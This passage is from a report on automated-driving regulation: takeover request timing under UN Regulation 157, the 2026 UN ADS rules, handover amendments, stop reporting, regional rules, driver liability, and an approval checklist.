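| Event | Examples | When the request is due | When the automatic stop may start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned event | The motorway exit on the route | Early enough for the car to stop before the event if nobody responds | 10 seconds after the request |
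| Unplanned event | Roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings | As soon as the car detects it | 10 seconds after the request |
| Failure of the system | One broken sensor | Immediately on detection | 10 seconds after the request |
| Severe failure | Loss of the control unit, power supply or brakes | Immediately on detection | At once |

One failed sensor, such as the dead radar, would normally count as an ordinary failure. The car must request a takeover at once and keep driving while it waits. It may slow down, but it may stop only if something such as an obstacle makes that necessary. It must strengthen the warning within four seconds. If the person still does not respond, the car stops itself with its hazard lights on, but it may not begin this stop until ten seconds after the request.

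The wait applies only to this final stop. A car that meets a stationary vehicle in its lane still has to brake for it, even one second after the request.

During the automatic stop, the car should aim to decelerate at no more than 4 m/s². It may brake harder for a moment to get the driver's attention, or after a severe failure. Once it has stopped, it must not move off until the driver acts, and the driver has to restart the car before using the system again.

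These figures determine how early the car must make a request before a planned event. With a ten-second wait and steady braking at 4 m/s², the shortest possible distance in metres is

distance = 10 × speed + speed² / (2 × 4)

where the speed is in metres per second.

| Speed | Latest point for the request | Time from request to standstill |
|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 201 m before the event | 14 s |
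| 95 km/h | 351 m | 17 s |
| 130 km/h | 524 m | 19 s |

An unplanned event may leave less time. If a car travelling at 130 kilometres an hour first detects roadworks 250 metres ahead, it will reach them in 7 seconds. It needs 163 metres to stop when braking at 4 m/s², so it has to start braking within 2.4 seconds, long before the ten seconds are up. The person can take over during the braking, but the car cannot rely on that.

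The regulation also requires the car to check that someone is available to take over. That person must be in the seat with the belt fastened, and the car must have detected at least two signs that they are alert, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, within the last 30 seconds. Otherwise the car warns them, and after 15 seconds it has to request a takeover. If the person falls asleep, up to 55 seconds may pass before the automatic stop begins (30 + 15 + 10). In that time the car covers 917 metres at 60 kilometres an hour and almost 2 kilometres at 130. This delay is acceptable if the ADS is working normally, because the ADS is still driving.

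Regulation 157's timetable suits planned events much better than a sudden loss of sensors. A car that has lost all its forward sensors should brake at once. But the regulation waives the ten-second wait only for severe failures, and even then it permits an immediate stop without requiring one. The manufacturer declares which failures will trigger an immediate stop, so an approval authority should examine that list closely.

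### The UN rules of June 2026

The two sets of UN rules adopted on 24 June 2026 are much broader, covering automated driving in general, including robotaxis with no fallback user. One is a UN Regulation, provisionally numbered 185, for countries whose authorities approve vehicles before sale. The other is Global Technical Regulation No. 26, which also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

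Countries have six months from 30 July 2026 to object to the UN Regulation, according to a treaty notice from the United Nations (2026). Unless more than a fifth of them object, it enters into force when that period ends, on about 30 January 2027 at the earliest. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave an earlier expected date for the rules, about a month after the vote.

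Regulation 157 sets numerical requirements for manufacturers, while the new rules mostly require them to make a convincing case for safety. A co-chair of the drafting group explained that the new rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring of cars in use than on strict pass-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a page on a website that tracks vehicle rules.

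A safety case is a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that the ADS poses no unreasonable risk, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). For the car with the dead radar, a manufacturer might claim that the car stays safe for ten seconds after the failure. It could argue that the cameras detect vehicles far enough ahead once the car has slowed to 95 kilometres an hour. The evidence would be results from tests in which engineers switched off the radar. Authorities may ask for demonstrations, audits or further tests if they doubt any part of the case.

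Unlike a fixed ten-second wait, a safety case can fit designs that nobody imagined when the rules were written. But two authorities may accept different boundaries for similar cars. A guidance document should reduce these differences, and the UN forum may adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026).

After a failure, the car must seek what the new rules call a "mitigated risk condition". GlobalAutoRegs summarises a British paper that lists the reasons for doing so: a collision, a fault, a remote order to switch the feature off, leaving the operational design domain, or a fallback user who does not take over. The car may come to rest in its lane, on the shoulder or in a parking space, and Canada has proposed naming these examples in the text. Amendments drafted in May 2026 included a deceleration of 4 m/s² for the fallback,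 the same figure as in Regulation 157 (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026)).

SAE International wants the guidance to make clear that a car leaving its domain must aim to stop in a safe location that complies with traffic rules, whether or not it has a fallback user. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) describes the proposal.

### Proposed changes to the handover

Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, have already asked for changes to the parts of the new rules that deal with handovers. GlobalAutoRegs describes their proposals of September and October 2026:

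- If there is too little time for a safe handover, a car with a fallback user should stop by itself.
- An early notice that a request is coming should not start the clock for the handover.
- The request should combine a light with a sound or vibration, and get stronger if the person does not respond.
- The car should suspend films and other activities that it provides as soon as the handover procedure starts.
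- The car should reduce its own steering and braking gradually as the person takes over, and increase them again if the vehicle becomes unsafe.
- Before it hands over, the car should check that the person is in a position to use the controls, is looking at relevant parts of the scene and has responded appropriately.

Most of these fit the evidence on takeovers. Drivers respond more than a second faster to a sound or vibration than to a light alone, and their steering in the Leeds simulator took up to 40 seconds to settle. Continued assistance from the car would protect them during that period, but it would need a clear limit because a car with a faulty sensor might resist a person who is steering correctly.

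Suspending films would have limited benefit because the proposal covers only activities that the car provides. The person could still be holding a paperback or a phone, and holding a device delays a takeover much more than watching a fixed screen.

The most important proposal is that the car should stop when there is too little time for a person to take over. Without it, a manufacturer might argue that the car is allowed to hand over control two seconds before a crash because it has a fallback user. None of these changes is law yet, and the UN group working on them has until January 2029 to deliver its drafts.

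### Reporting stops that go wrong

The new rules require manufacturers to report when an ADS needed to reach a mitigated risk condition but failed to. These reports should show authorities whether the automatic stop works as well on real roads as the manufacturer claimed in the safety case.

But a car can also reach that condition in a dangerous place. In an April 2026 proposal, SAE International pointed out that the regulation does not require a report if the car stops in an unsafe location or conflicts with other traffic on the way there (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026)). It also noted that the regulation does not define an unsafe location.

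In July, the experts drafting the guidance added an example of a failure that manufacturers should report, in which the automated driving system does not enter a safe state in the way the safety case describes. They removed the wording on the choice of where to stop and postponed a decision on stops that contribute to a collision, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Under this approach, the robotaxi stops on Wuhan's ring roads might not count as failures if the manufacturer had documented stopping in the lane as the intended response.

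That gap is serious because a manufacturer could make its reports look better by choosing an easier stop. An authority can close it by asking manufacturers to report every automatic stop, including where the car stopped and for how long. Most of these stops will be harmless, so the reports will take more work to read, but without them nobody can tell how often cars stop in live lanes.

Authorities can also look for danger before a crash happens. The European Commission's researchers tested several warning measures on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from everyday driving. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at telling crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.832. These measures might show that an ADS often leaves too little room after a sensor fault, but they would be less useful for a car that has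 already stopped in a junction.

### Europe, China and the United States

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) allows a vehicle with both a manual and a fully automated mode to switch between them only at a standstill, which avoids the problem of sudden takeovers. For Level 3 cars, such as the one with the dead radar, the European Union relies on UN Regulation 157.

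Under EU rules, neither an on-board operator nor a remote operator may drive a fully automated vehicle. Either can ask the ADS to move a stopped car to a better place nearby at up to 6 kilometres an hour. Tesla's American system, which is meant for much the same task, would not comply because it lets a remote operator steer at up to 10 miles an hour.

The EU also limits registrations of most of these vehicles under its special scheme to 1,500 a year for each type. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) is a step towards lifting that limit for cars that park themselves. These cars may drive at no more than 30 kilometres an hour, and must go straight to a minimal risk condition if they detect damage or misuse. Self-parking cars are a sensible place to start, since stopping in a car park seldom endangers anyone.

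Germany and Switzerland follow the EU approach but are more specific about the remote supervisor, whom German law calls the *Technische Aufsicht*. Kröger and Brettin report that the rules set detailed qualifications in some cases, including a driving licence, training with the manufacturer and the ability to stay attentive during monotonous work. Bainbridge's account of vigilance suggests that nobody can stay attentive in this way for a whole shift. The EU rules require a car that relies on a remote operator to provide camera views of its interior and surroundings, which should help more than requiring the operator to stay attentive.

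China published its first mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, GB 44721-2026, on 30 July 2026. It replaces a voluntary standard from 2024 (SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System*). It takes effect on 1 July 2027 for new vehicle types and 1 July 2028 for all types (GlobalAutoRegs). The standard does not cover automated parking (Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems*, 2026).

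The Chinese standard is stricter than the original Regulation 157 about where a car should stop. If the fallback user of a Level 3 car does not take over, the car must be able to change lanes and must try to stop at the roadside, where it will not obstruct traffic. It may stop in its lane only if a severe failure makes it unsafe to reach the roadside. The user can still intervene during the manoeuvre. A Level 4 car must meet similar requirements and may also stop in another safe area.

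After the Wuhan stoppage, 凤凰网科技 reported a requirement that cars cope without remote help. The draft that officials completed on 16 June also contained this requirement. The published standard covers remote assistance too, according to TechNode. If it keeps the draft's requirement, a car that stops on a ring road when it loses contact with its server will be hard to approve.

The UN rules are less developed on what an automated driving system should do when it does not get the remote support it expects. A British paper from October 2026 suggests that the drafting group might propose requirements for this situation. For now, the answer depends largely on the manufacturer's safety case.

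In the United States, no federal authority approves an automated vehicle before it goes on sale. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the federal safety standards and publish voluntary assessments of their automated systems. NHTSA can order a recall if it finds a defect, and states can restrict driverless cars, as California did when it suspended Cruise's driverless permits in 2023. Regulators mostly use these powers after something has gone wrong.

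The new global regulation does not change this by itself. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country in the agreement is expected to start the process of adopting all or part of the regulation, but can decline by giving its reasons in writing. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance, with possible chapters on safety cases, remote assistance, roadworks and what a car should do after a crash. The public can comment until at least 31 July 2027.

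These rules also differ in which human driver the ADS has to match. The UN rules use a competent and careful driver. The EU compares the ADS with a manually driven vehicle in a comparable service, which for a robotaxi would presumably mean an ordinary taxi. The Scottish Law Commission, which helped prepare Britain's law, considered three standards: safer than the average driver, as safe as a competent and careful driver, and as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault. Some respondents to its consultation thought all three were too low. The choice affects when control should pass to a person, since an automatic stop may be better than what the average driver would do but worse than what a careful fallback user would do.

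### Who answers for a crash during a handover

A rule may specify when a person has to take over without settling whether it is fair to blame them afterwards. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues that people tend to blame the nearest human operator when an automated system fails, even if that person had little control over it. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, because the operator absorbs the blame and protects the reputation of the technology and the company that made it.

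Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and Air France flight 447. Prosecutors charged the Uber safety driver in Tempe but not her employer, which fits the same pattern, although the driver's inattention was a real cause of the crash. A fallback user is at greater risk of undeserved blame, because the designers have told the user that it is acceptable to stop watching the road.

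Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driver's seat (the "user-in-charge") cannot commit an offence through the way the car drives while an approved feature is driving. If the car runs a red light, regulators deal with the company that obtained the approval. The user still has to wear a seat belt, insure the car and stay fit to drive.

A transition demand starts a countdown, and the immunity lasts until the countdown ends. The Act requires the countdown to be long enough for the person to take over, and the car has to handle the situation safely if the person does not respond. The table shows how the rule would work with a ten-second countdown.

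| Time after the request | Who is driving | Is the user immune? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds, hands still on a book | The ADS | Yes |
| 3 seconds, after the user takes the wheel | The user | No |
| 9 seconds, if the user has not responded | The ADS | Yes |
| 12 seconds, if the user has not responded | The ADS, which is stopping the car | No |

This answers much of Elish's objection. Nobody can blame the user for what the car did before the request, or for needing a few seconds to put down a book. The company also has a reason to make the request early, since it is responsible for the driving in the meantime.

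The rule protects people less well when they take over quickly or without a request. Someone who grabs the wheel after three seconds becomes the driver at once and loses the immunity they would have kept by waiting, though their steering may stay unsteady for another half a minute. A court would judge their driving by the standard expected of a competent and careful driver in the circumstances, so they would not necessarily be guilty, but they might have to defend themselves. A user who takes over without a request because they notice a danger that the ADS has missed faces the same problem.

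The user's immunity also ends abruptly when the countdown does. In the earlier example of older people who were reading, about 12,000 in every million would not have started to drive after ten seconds. They would lose their immunity even though they had done only what the feature allowed. In practice this matters only if the car is then involved in an offence or hits someone. A good automatic stop therefore protects the user legally as well as physically, because it leaves little for anyone to answer for.

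Under a British law of 2018, a self-driving car's insurer compensates anyone the car injures and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. Victims therefore don't have to prove who was in control just before the crash.

Prosecutors and insurers still need to know what happened, and a record that shows only who had control can mislead them. Regulation 157 requires the car to log each takeover request, the reason for it and when the system switched off. The new UN rules add camera images from 7 seconds before an event to 7 seconds after it (GlobalAutoRegs). If a crash comes 9 seconds after a request, the images will miss the first 2 seconds of the handover. The log should also show what the car had detected, what messages it gave the person and which controls worked.

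### A checklist for judging a proposed boundary

An approval authority can ask a manufacturer for specific evidence for each part of a proposed boundary. It does not have to accept the manufacturer's assurance that a person or the car will cope with a failure.

| Question | Evidence to demand |
|---|---|
| Who responds to each failure, and who is the backup? | A list of failures with the time available, what still works, and the exact conditions that trigger a takeover request |
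| Does the car detect the failure in time? | Results from deliberately caused faults, listed by type and weighted by how often each occurs on the road, with late detections counted as misses |
| Can ordinary users take over in the time allowed? | Tests on untrained people facing their first emergency request, including older people and people holding a phone, with the slowest times as well as the average |
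| Is the car safe if nobody responds? | Track tests with an unresponsive person at the highest permitted speed, on bends as well as straight roads |
| Can one fault or attack disable both the system and its backup? | Tests that cut the main power supply and computer, and tests of the brake pedal while an attacker controls the main computer, alongside the manufacturer's approval under UN Regulation 155 |
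| Where will the car stop? | The share of stops in live lanes, tunnels and junctions across the whole operational design domain, and the roads it excludes as a result |
| Can a person override the car on purpose but not by accident? | Tests of firm steering and braking, knocks to the wheel, and a person who brakes without holding the wheel |
| What happens if remote help is late or unavailable? | Tests with the connection cut, and a simulated city-wide event in which hundreds of cars request help at once |
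| Who decides that a stopped car may move? | The written procedure, and proof that this person can see whether someone is under or beside the car |
| Will the record show who could have prevented a crash? | A sample log that covers the whole handover, including the information the person received |
| What would make the authority restrict the approval? | Agreed limits for missed takeovers and unsafe stops per million miles, with reports of every automatic stop |

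The higher the takeover success rate a manufacturer claims, the more people it should test. If a boundary is justified only when more than 96% of takeovers succeed, a test in which 75 representative users all take over in time is just enough to support it with 95% confidence. If the threshold is 99%, the manufacturer needs about 300 users. If anyone in either group fails, the manufacturer has to test more people or improve the automatic stop.

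An authority can respond to weak evidence by narrowing the approval instead of refusing it. Suppose a manufacturer shows that its car reliably recognises a blocked lane from 200 metres away. That gives a fallback user ten seconds at 72 kilometres an hour but only five and a half at 130. The authority could approve the feature up to 72, or allow 130 once the manufacturer shows that the car can stop for a blocked lane without the user's help.
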